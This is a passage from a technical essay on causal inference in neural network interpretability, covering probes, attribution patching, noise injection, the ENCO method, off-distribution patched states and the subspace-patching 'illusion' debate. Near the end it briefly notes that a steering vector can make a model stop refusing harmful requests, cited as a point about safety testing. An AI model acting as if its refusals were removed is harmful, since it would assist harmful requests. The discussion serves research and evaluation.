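Small groups also make the coefficients noisy, and noise alone could make the probes look biased. The researchers simulated the case where every true coefficient equalled the gradient-based effect and the estimates differed from it only through sampling error. In these simulations, the median effect was 7% to 23% of the estimated coefficient. The observed values of 3% to 5% were lower than in any of the 20,000 simulations for each model, so the probes are biased. But because noise also contributes to the gap, taking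 "a few percent" as the size of that bias overestimates it.

Sampling error could explain most of the sign disagreements for small pushes. The simulations produced opposite signs in 39% to 45% of cases, compared with 22% to 36% in the real data. Better evidence comes from the 141 feature–task pairs whose coefficient and effect were both clearly different from zero, 27 of which had opposite signs. A larger experiment would reduce sampling error but not the bias from curvature or omitted variables.

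### Choosing features instead of predicting effects

A method can predict effects poorly and still rank features usefully. Guo and colleagues tested the rankings produced by FDFI, an observational score that measures a feature's importance while allowing for correlations between features. They used FDFI to pick candidates in 28 combinations of model and task. They then pushed each candidate by as much as its highest recorded activation to find the one with the largest effect per unit of push. The gradient ranked that feature first in 16 of the 28 combinations, FDFI in three and the probe coefficient in one. Random guessing would have been right in about 3.3.

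In one example, Gemma-2-9B answered the prompt about Turkey with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Removing the feature that FDFI ranked first changed this to 0.353, while removing the feature it ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. The researchers limited their choice of example to tasks on which the gradient had done better, so this is an illustration rather than a typical case.

FDFI did better at choosing sets of features. The researchers used each method to select up to ten features per task, then removed them all together on new prompts. The sets chosen by gradient had larger effects than those chosen by correlation, rank test or probe coefficient in all 28 combinations, but larger effects than FDFI's sets in only 23. In Gemma-2-2B, FDFI's sets had larger effects on average than the gradient's, and the gradient had no clear overall advantage over FDFI once the analysis allowed for differences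 between tasks. FDFI uses no gradients or interventions, so recordings can apparently help to find a group of features worth testing, even when they can't identify the most influential one.

Determinism plays only an indirect role in these results. The models had no noise, but a linear probe doesn't need any. The probes were less accurate because features moved together and the output was a curved function of the activations. When the researchers removed features, another problem was that many of them fired only at tokens the probe didn't read. These problems would also exist in a noisy network. The lack of noise matters more when a researcher tries to remove the omitted-variable error by holding more activations fixed, because this leaves the feature with less and less variation of its own.

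### Neuroscience methods on a computer chip

Neuroscientists have the same difficulty checking their methods, because nobody fully understands how a brain works. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, therefore applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated MOS 6502 microprocessor. The simulation reproduces the state of all 3,510 transistors exactly. Jonas and Kording recorded the chip as it started up the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

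They used Granger causality to look for links between five regions of the chip: two parts of the instruction decoder, the status bits, the registers, and the accumulator (where the chip stores the results of arithmetic). For each region they added up the switching of nearby transistors and smoothed the total over time, to imitate the recordings that electrodes make in brain tissue. When they tested one region's influence on another, they also took the past of the remaining regions into account. Jonas and Kording describe four of the results in enough detail to check:

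| Link | Result of the analysis | Actual design |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder to status bits | Found | Real |
| Registers to accumulator | Found | Real |
| Between the two parts of the decoder | Found in Donkey Kong | The parts work independently |
| Accumulator to registers | Not found in Pitfall | Real |

Two of these are right and two are wrong. With five regions, each game has 20 possible arrows. Jonas and Kording give no overall error rate, so we can't compare the method with an empty graph as we could for CircuitLasso. They conclude that the analysis gives limited insight into how the processor works.

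Jonas and Kording list the chip's determinism among the differences that should make it easier to analyse than a brain, but determinism can be a drawback for causal discovery. If every transistor were recorded, the chip's complete state and inputs would determine what happens next, so the past of any single transistor would add nothing to the prediction. This probably doesn't explain the errors in the table, because the researchers analysed totals for whole regions. A total doesn't show which transistors switched, and the missing detail acts like noise, as unrecorded units do in a neural network.

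Several other causes seem more likely. Summing over a region can mix signals with different roles, some of which may come from neighbouring circuits. A shared clock also drives the whole chip, so the two parts of the decoder could predict each other without communicating. Kispersky and colleagues found a similar false link in the crab's rhythmic circuit. In a separate analysis, Jonas and Kording reduced the activity of all the transistors to six components, one of which closely followed the clock.

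A positivity violation may explain the missing link in Pitfall. The recordings cover only the start of each game, with nobody playing, and the Granger analysis used 100 excerpts of one millisecond each. The chip can copy a value from the accumulator to a register, but the program may rarely have done so during those excerpts, or only in situations that the registers' own past already predicted. If so, recordings of more varied programs could reveal the link. Jonas and Kording similarly note that the six components can't reflect computations that the chip didn't perform during the recordings.

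Simple correlations were also misleading. A few transistors switched at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel drawn on the screen, as a visual neuron's firing might. The researchers knew from the design that these transistors were not directly involved in setting the brightness, and they suspect that the switching rates and the brightness both varied with the stage of the game. Pairwise correlations, by contrast, understated how dependent the transistors were on each other. Most pairs in a sample of 64 transistors were almost uncorrelated, but a model that treated the transistors as independent failed badly at predicting how many would switch together. Checking SAE features in pairs can miss redundancy for the same reason.

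Jonas and Kording also disabled the transistors one at a time. About 1,560 were necessary for all three games, a similar number for none, and 186 for exactly one. These are true causal effects, but the transistors carry out simple operations such as addition, not functions specific to a game such as Donkey Kong. A fourth game might need a different selection of them. Testing only three programs limited what the researchers could learn from both interventions and recordings.

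## What extra information removes the limits, and what does it cost?

Besides recording activations, interpretability researchers can choose the inputs, read the weights, compute gradients, add noise and override any unit. These methods can identify effects that recordings alone cannot, but the most powerful ones do so by putting the network in states it never enters on its own.

### Prompts that differ in one respect

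The smallest change from passive recording is to write the inputs instead of sampling them. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) used pairs of prompts based on the Mary-and-John task. One prompt says that Mary and John went to the store, the other that John and Mary did, and both continue with John giving someone a book. Only the order of the names differs, so it must cause any difference in the activations or the output. The topic stays the same, so it can't create a spurious link like the one between hunger and "-self" in the CircuitLasso study.

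Such a pair identifies the effect of name order, but not the effect of any one unit, because changing the order changes many activations at once and the pair doesn't show which of them the output depends on. Another pair that changes only some of those activations can narrow down which ones matter. But no choice of prompts can distinguish the earlier example's two networks, which have the same recordings, because $h$ equals $\max(0, x)$ for every $x$.

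Steering adds a fixed vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove that this almost surely produces a state that no prompt produces exactly. Their proof starts from the fact, noted earlier, that the states prompts can produce are isolated points. It covers transformers with smooth activation functions and randomly drawn initial weights, and they argue that the result extends to trained models. Even if the vector is chosen to match another prompt's state at one token, the steered state almost surely differs from that prompt's state at the next token.

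The theorem may limit designed inputs less severely than it seems to, because it doesn't establish how far an edited state is from the isolated points. Even an edit of one part in a billion would almost surely miss them. A researcher needs to know whether some prompt comes close enough for the network to treat the two states alike. Mishra and colleagues looked for such prompts in three models and found no close match, but they couldn't search every prompt.

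Their proof builds on an earlier result that two different prompts almost surely leave a model in different states, so a single activation vector in principle identifies the text that produced it. This is a problem for positivity because holding the whole residual stream fixed at the last token also fixes the prompt and every other activation.

### Reading the weights

Anyone with the weights can draw the graph that the PC algorithm struggles to find. As the first section explained, causal discovery is therefore unnecessary for individual units, but the graph doesn't show which connections matter for a given behaviour. It can also be enormous. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations in the 70-billion-parameter language model Chinchilla on a 1,024-token prompt, counting each neuron once per token.

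To draw the graph, the researcher also has to choose its components. If each layer of a transformer is one component, the graph is trivial, because the residual stream connects every layer to every later one. Features are harder to choose, because the weights determine how any given direction in the activations affects the next layer, but not which directions correspond to concepts.

Examining a model's weights can answer some causal questions that recordings of its activations can't. A feedforward block in GPT-2 Small has 3,072 hidden units, and its last matrix maps their values to 768 numbers. Changes along at least 2,304 independent directions among the hidden units therefore have no effect on anything later in the model, and linear algebra can find these directions without running it. Activity along one of them could still predict the output perfectly, so recordings alone could not show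 that it has no effect, however much text they covered.

Beyond a single matrix, we can seldom read a unit's effect directly from the weights, because the effect passes through many nonlinear layers and depends on the input. Finding it requires either differentiating the network or running it with the unit changed.

### Gradients and attribution patching

In the same example at $x = 2$, the gradient of $y$ with respect to $h$ is 1 in network 1 and 0 in network 2, so one backward pass distinguishes two networks that a billion recordings could not. A gradient measures the effect of a very small change in $h$ with the input held fixed. The recordings never contain such a change, because the input determines $h$. The gradient therefore gives information about states just outside the recorded ones, using calculus instead of overriding the unit.

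Attribution patching uses gradients to approximate activation patching. For a component $n$, an original prompt $x$ and a reference prompt $x'$, the estimated effect on an output score $L$ is

$$\hat I(n) = \big(n(x') - n(x)\big)^\top \frac{\partial L}{\partial n},$$

where the gradient comes from the run on the original prompt. Two forward passes and one backward pass give the estimate for every component at once. Exact patching needs a forward pass for each component, which could mean billions.

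The formula assumes that the output changes at a constant rate between the two values. Kramár and colleagues describe two ways this assumption can hide an important component.

- **Saturated attention.** Suppose a head divides its attention between two tokens and gives the first a share of $1/(1 + e^{-s})$. If patching moves $s$ from 5 to −5, the share falls from 0.993 to 0.007. But the curve is nearly flat at $s = 5$, with a slope of 0.0066, so the gradient predicts a fall of only 0.066. That is about 15 times too small.
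- **Cancelling effects.** Suppose a component raises the score by 10 directly and lowers it by 9 through later layers, for a net effect of 1. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 11%, the estimate is 0.01, which is a hundred times too small.

For the first problem, they recompute the attention exactly and use gradients only for the rest of the network. For the second, they repeat the backward pass with one layer blocked at a time, so the two effects no longer cancel. In a test on Pythia-12B, both changes reduced the number of important components missed, and the attention fix accounted for most of the improvement.

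Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, argue that such fixes are incomplete because most of the error comes from nonlinearity further downstream. If patching changes an activation by $\delta$, the error is

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta + \text{smaller terms},$$

where $H$ contains the second derivatives of the score through the whole rest of the network. For neurons in three families of models, this curvature was 2 to 66 times as large as that of the neuron's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Using the neuron's own curvature as a correction gave errors above 750%, worse than no correction at all.

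The correction term takes about three times as long to compute as one backward pass. When the correction is about as large as the estimate itself, the estimate is unreliable. On Llama-3.1-8B, splitting the change into five steps and correcting each one reduced the error by up to 82%.

The two papers conflict less than Zhang and Wang suggest. They compare curvatures for neurons, whereas the attention fix applies to queries and keys, which feed directly into the function that saturates. Neither correction helps when a patch crosses a kink. If $y = \max(0, z)$ and a patch moves $z$ from 2 to −1, $y$ falls by 2. The gradient predicts a fall of 3, and the second-order correction is zero because the function is straight on both sides of the kink.

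Gradients are probably most useful for screening. When Guo and colleagues removed single features, the gradient usually had the same sign as the measured effect. Kramár and colleagues recommend ranking components by gradient, then patching the top ones to measure their effects exactly. They also patch random groups of the remaining components, which gives a statistical upper bound on the size of any effect the ranking missed.

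### Adding noise

Adding noise to a unit removes the positivity violation. If the unit's value is changed from $f(x)$ to $f(x) + \varepsilon$, with a new $\varepsilon$ drawn from a normal distribution on each run, every value of the unit has a positive probability density at every input. Nothing else in the network influences $\varepsilon$, so there is also no confounding. A regression of the output on $\varepsilon$ estimates the average gradient of the output with respect to the unit, over the range that the noise covers. With separate noise for every unit, one set of runs gives an estimate for all of them.

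This is an inefficient way to obtain a gradient, though. Suppose the prompt stays fixed and 1,000 noisy units have equally large effects. Each unit then accounts for a thousandth of the output's variance, so its correlation with the output is about 0.03. Estimating that correlation to within 10% takes around 100,000 runs, while one backward pass gives all 1,000 gradients exactly. Noise makes more sense for someone who can't differentiate the network or who wants an average over larger changes.

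Larger noise also changes the system under study. Suppose a unit computes $\max(0, z)$ and $z$ is −1 on some prompt, so the unit is off. If the researcher adds noise with a standard deviation of 1 to $z$, the unit comes on in 16% of runs and its output averages 0.08. A later unit that adds up the outputs of a thousand such units receives about 83 instead of 0. A discovery method might then correctly recover the noisy network's graph, but some of the arrows could come from units that are off in the original network.

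*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) measures how far noise, steering and patching moved the activations of Gemma 3. The altered activations had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the originals and were 0.91 to 1.10 times as long, and the paper concludes that they stayed well within natural variation. The lengths support this, but the cosines are weaker evidence. At the same positions, 95% of pairs of natural activations had a cosine of at least 0.997, so an altered activation with a cosine of 0.991 would be unusual despite being above 0.99. A comparison with a neighbouring token is more convincing, because the interventions moved the activations there about as far but had a markedly different effect on the model's stated confidence.

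### Why interventions identify what recordings can't

Take the chain that defeated both exact search and regression, in which $A$ is a fair coin, $H$ copies $A$, and $O$ copies $H$. The rival explanation is that $O$ copies $A$ directly. The table shows how often each explanation predicts $O$ correctly:

| Data | "$O$ copies $H$" | "$O$ copies $A$" |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings | 100% | 100% |
| Experiments that set $A$ at random | 100% | 100% |
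| Experiments that set $H$ at random | 100% | 50% |

Setting $H$ at random makes it independent of its input, so the data now include runs in which $A$ and $H$ differ. Setting $A$ at random doesn't help, because $A$ still determines $H$. The researcher has to intervene on the unit whose effect is being tested, or at least on something between it and the rival cause.

Lippe, Cohen and Gavves (2021), in *Efficient Neural Causal Discovery without Acyclicity Constraints*, turned this principle into a discovery method called ENCO. It relies on the fact that a true causal equation keeps working when an experiment changes some other variable, while a coincidental one may not. The method alternates between two stages:

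1. Using the recordings, train a small neural network for each variable to predict it from various subsets of the others.
2. Sample candidate graphs and test the trained networks on experiments that set one variable at a time at random. Make an arrow more likely if including it improves the predictions by more than a small penalty, and less likely otherwise.

ENCO doesn't strictly need faithfulness because the experiments provide the missing evidence, and Lippe and colleagues say this lets it handle deterministic variables. On a benchmark graph of 413 variables, many of them deterministic, ENCO made two errors on average, compared with about 422 for an earlier method that also used interventions.

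ENCO also did well on dense graphs, which are more like neural networks. On noisy graphs of 25 variables with all 300 possible edges, it made about nine errors. A hybrid method that used recordings to find the edges and experiments only to orient them made about 283 errors. Experiments therefore have to help decide which edges exist as well as orient them.

The guarantee for ENCO requires an experiment on every variable and no hidden common causes. It also assumes that the first stage learns every conditional distribution accurately, which exact determinism can prevent. In the copying chain, $A$ and $H$ are always equal in the training data, so a network trained to predict $O$ from both makes arbitrary predictions for runs where they differ. ENCO may still find the right graph, because the network that uses $H$ alone predicts correctly, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

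Lippe and colleagues describe a related difficulty that can arise when $X_1$ almost determines $X_2$ and a third variable depends mainly on $X_1$. An experiment on $X_2$ can then make $X_2$ look like a misleading predictor of the third variable, even though it is a real cause. They did not see this in their tests.

Experimenting on every variable takes many runs. GPT-2 with 32,768 SAE features at each of its 12 layers has about 393,000 features, so 200 runs per feature would total about 79 million. But a researcher with a specific question doesn't need to reconstruct the whole graph. Because there is no noise, rerunning a prompt once with a change is enough to measure the effect of that change on that prompt.

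### States that no input produces

The drawback of interventions is that they can create unnatural combinations of activations. Grant and colleagues prove that this is nearly unavoidable when researchers patch individual coordinates. Suppose the natural states fill a disc of radius 1, with (1, 0) and (0, 1) on its edge. Patching the second coordinate of (0, 1) into (1, 0) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and therefore outside the disc. With enough patches, this happens for every shape except a box whose sides are parallel to the axes.

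Coordinate patching is sure to stay inside the support only if the support is a box, meaning that every value of one coordinate occurs with every value of the others. This is essentially what positivity requires, and where positivity holds, recordings could in principle have given the answer without patching.

Grant and colleagues found divergence in real networks with three common methods: adding the difference between two groups' average activations, replacing activations with an SAE's reconstruction, and swapping a learned part of the activations between inputs. In each case, the altered activations were further from the natural ones than two sets of natural activations were from each other.

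Some divergence is harmless. If later weights map a direction to zero, moving along it changes nothing downstream. If later layers use only the sign of a variable, an unnatural size has no effect as long as the sign is right. Whether divergence matters depends on the claim, because a change that doesn't affect a layer's total output can still mislead someone studying the separate terms in that total.

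Grant and colleagues give a small example of the harmful kind. A circuit reads four activations and has three units:

$$u_1 = \max(0,\ 0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5), \quad u_2 = \max(0,\ h_2 - 0.5), \quad u_3 = \max(0,\ h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4).$$

It assigns an input to class A if the units add up to more than zero. The researcher takes the average difference between the two classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and adds it to the class B states.

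| State | $(h_1, h_2, h_3, h_4)$ | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | $u_3$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, first | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, second | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

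Both patched states count as class A, so the patch appears to have worked. But the first counts only because of $u_3$, which is off in every natural state, so that result doesn't show how the circuit normally recognises class A.

As a safeguard, they suggest moving a patched state to the nearest mixture of natural class A states. For the first patched state this gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), where the total is 0 and the effect disappears. They take this as confirmation that the effect came from divergence, but it is less convincing than it looks, because the new state is the average of the two class A states and no input produces it either. The same correction removes the effect of the second patch, which used only a unit that class A uses naturally.

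A patch can also pass every test a researcher runs and still produce unnatural behavior in an untested context. In an extended version of the circuit, the first patched state gives class A until a separate context variable passes 0.75, and class C after that. No natural state gives class C while the variable is below 1. A researcher who tested only values below 0.75 would miss the problem, and testing every context is infeasible.

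### A training loss that keeps patches closer to natural states

Some methods learn which part of the activations to swap. Grant and colleagues propose adding a penalty to their training. For each patched state $\hat h$, they average natural states that have the intended combination of variable values. They call the average $h_{CL}$ and compute

$$\mathcal{L}_{CL} = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \hat h - h_{CL} \rVert^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(\hat h, h_{CL}).$$

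Minimising this penalty pulls the patched state towards the average. In an experiment on a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small weight on the penalty reduced the divergence without lowering the patches' success rate. In a synthetic task, using the penalty instead of the usual objective reduced the divergence from 0.032 to 0.007 and helped the learned patches work on classes outside the training set.

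The method averages natural examples of the intended combination, so it can't be used when that combination never occurs, which is when a researcher most needs an intervention. Grant and colleagues also say that reducing divergence lowers the risk of activating hidden pathways but doesn't eliminate it, and that they have no general way to tell harmful divergence from harmless. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) provides a test for methods that try to make this distinction. It gives real models extra pathways that have no effect on the benchmark's prompts, so researchers can know which interventions produce misleading results.

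### The subspace patching illusion

Makelov and colleagues describe a more specific way a patch can mislead. For example, a network might have $H_1 = x$, $H_2 = 0$ and $H_3 = x$, with output $2H_2 + H_3$. The output always equals $x$, and $H_3$ carries the signal. $H_1$ also varies with $x$ but has no effect on the output. Changing $H_2$ would affect the output, but $H_2$ is always 0.

Suppose a researcher patches from $x = 5$ into a run with $x = 1$, along the direction halfway between $H_1$ and $H_2$.

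1. The natural states are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). They differ by 4 in $H_1$ and by 0 in $H_2$.
2. The patch spreads this difference equally over the two units, adding 2 to each. The new state is (3, 2, 1).
3. The output is $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$, exactly as if $x$ were 5.

The direction therefore seems to carry $x$, even though $H_3$ hasn't changed. The variation in $H_1$ has activated $H_2$, a pathway that is inactive on every natural input.

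Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small, using their pairs of prompts with the names in opposite orders. They trained one direction in the hidden units of a feedforward block and another in the residual stream, each to make the model behave as if the names had switched places. To test for the illusion, they removed the part of each direction that later weights ignore. For the residual stream, they used the weights of the name-mover heads to approximate these later weights.

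| Patch | Reduction in the model's preference for the right name | Answers reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Feedforward direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same, without the ignored part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| All hidden units of the block | −8% | 0.0% |
| Residual stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same, without the ignored part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The feedforward direction lost most of its effect when Makelov and colleagues removed a part that should not matter, and patching the whole block had no useful effect. The residual stream direction passed both tests. They recommend patching in the residual stream because everything that reaches later layers at that token must pass through it. When they replaced the feedforward block's weights with random ones, they found a direction there with an even stronger effect, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that such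 directions reveal what the block has learned.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They regard these patches as discoveries about how networks represent information, and point out that the test also rejects correct explanations. In the small network, patching $H_3$ alone gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5. If we remove the part of the $H_3$ direction that the output weights ignore, the patch gives only 1.8, so the test would count $H_3$ as an illusion even though it carries the signal.

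They also object that the feedforward patch reversed only 4.2% of answers, on a task that GPT-2 gets right 91.6% of the time. They routinely find much higher rates in their own studies, sometimes around 85%, so they would read 4.2% as a failure to find anything. This criticism is fair for the name experiment but weaker for a second experiment on GPT-2 XL, in which learned directions often changed a fact the model recalled, even though patching the whole block had a negligible effect.

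Wu and colleagues argue less persuasively that these patches stay within natural variation by construction. Every natural state of the small network has the form $(x, 0, x)$, and both the misleading patch, (3, 2, 1), and the correct one, (1, 0, 5), break this pattern. A patch can therefore leave the support and still identify the right unit. The two patches can be told apart because the weights and the natural activations together show that $H_3$ normally carries the signal.

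### Effects inside and outside the support

A researcher who stays within the support can study only variation that occurs naturally. In the small network, this includes $H_1$ and $H_3$ rising together from 1 to 5. Measuring what happens when only one of them rises requires setting the activations to a combination outside the support.

Wu and colleagues defend the inside question, arguing that to understand how a network computes, one should study the variation that its inputs produce. They say the answer can't depend on a pathway that only an artificial state would activate, and that it is enough to predict what the network will do on similar inputs. Mishra and colleagues add a reason from safety testing. A steering vector that makes a model stop refusing harmful requests shows what someone with access to the activations can do, but not that a prompt could do the same. If the public can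 reach a model only through text, testers need evidence from prompts.

One reason to ask about states outside the recorded data is that natural variation can't separate $H_1$ from $H_3$. Someone who wants a causal graph usually wants to know which of the two the output depends on, and the recordings are compatible with either. Setting $H_3$ to 5 while holding $H_1$ at 1 answers this directly, although no input produces that state. Another reason is that new inputs may produce combinations that were absent from the sample.

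A researcher needs further checks before using an outside measurement as evidence about normal behaviour. Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far the altered states diverge and repeating the intervention in different contexts. They also suggest looking for units that become active only after the intervention, which would have exposed $u_3$ in their example. Some ambiguity remains even with these checks. For example, removing an attention head measures its contribution minus whatever its backups restore.

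Developers who plan to edit a model have less reason to worry about divergence. If they intend to delete a feature before release, they need to know how the model behaves without it, including any pathways that the deletion activates. The resulting internal states will be normal for the released model, even if they would be unnatural for the original.
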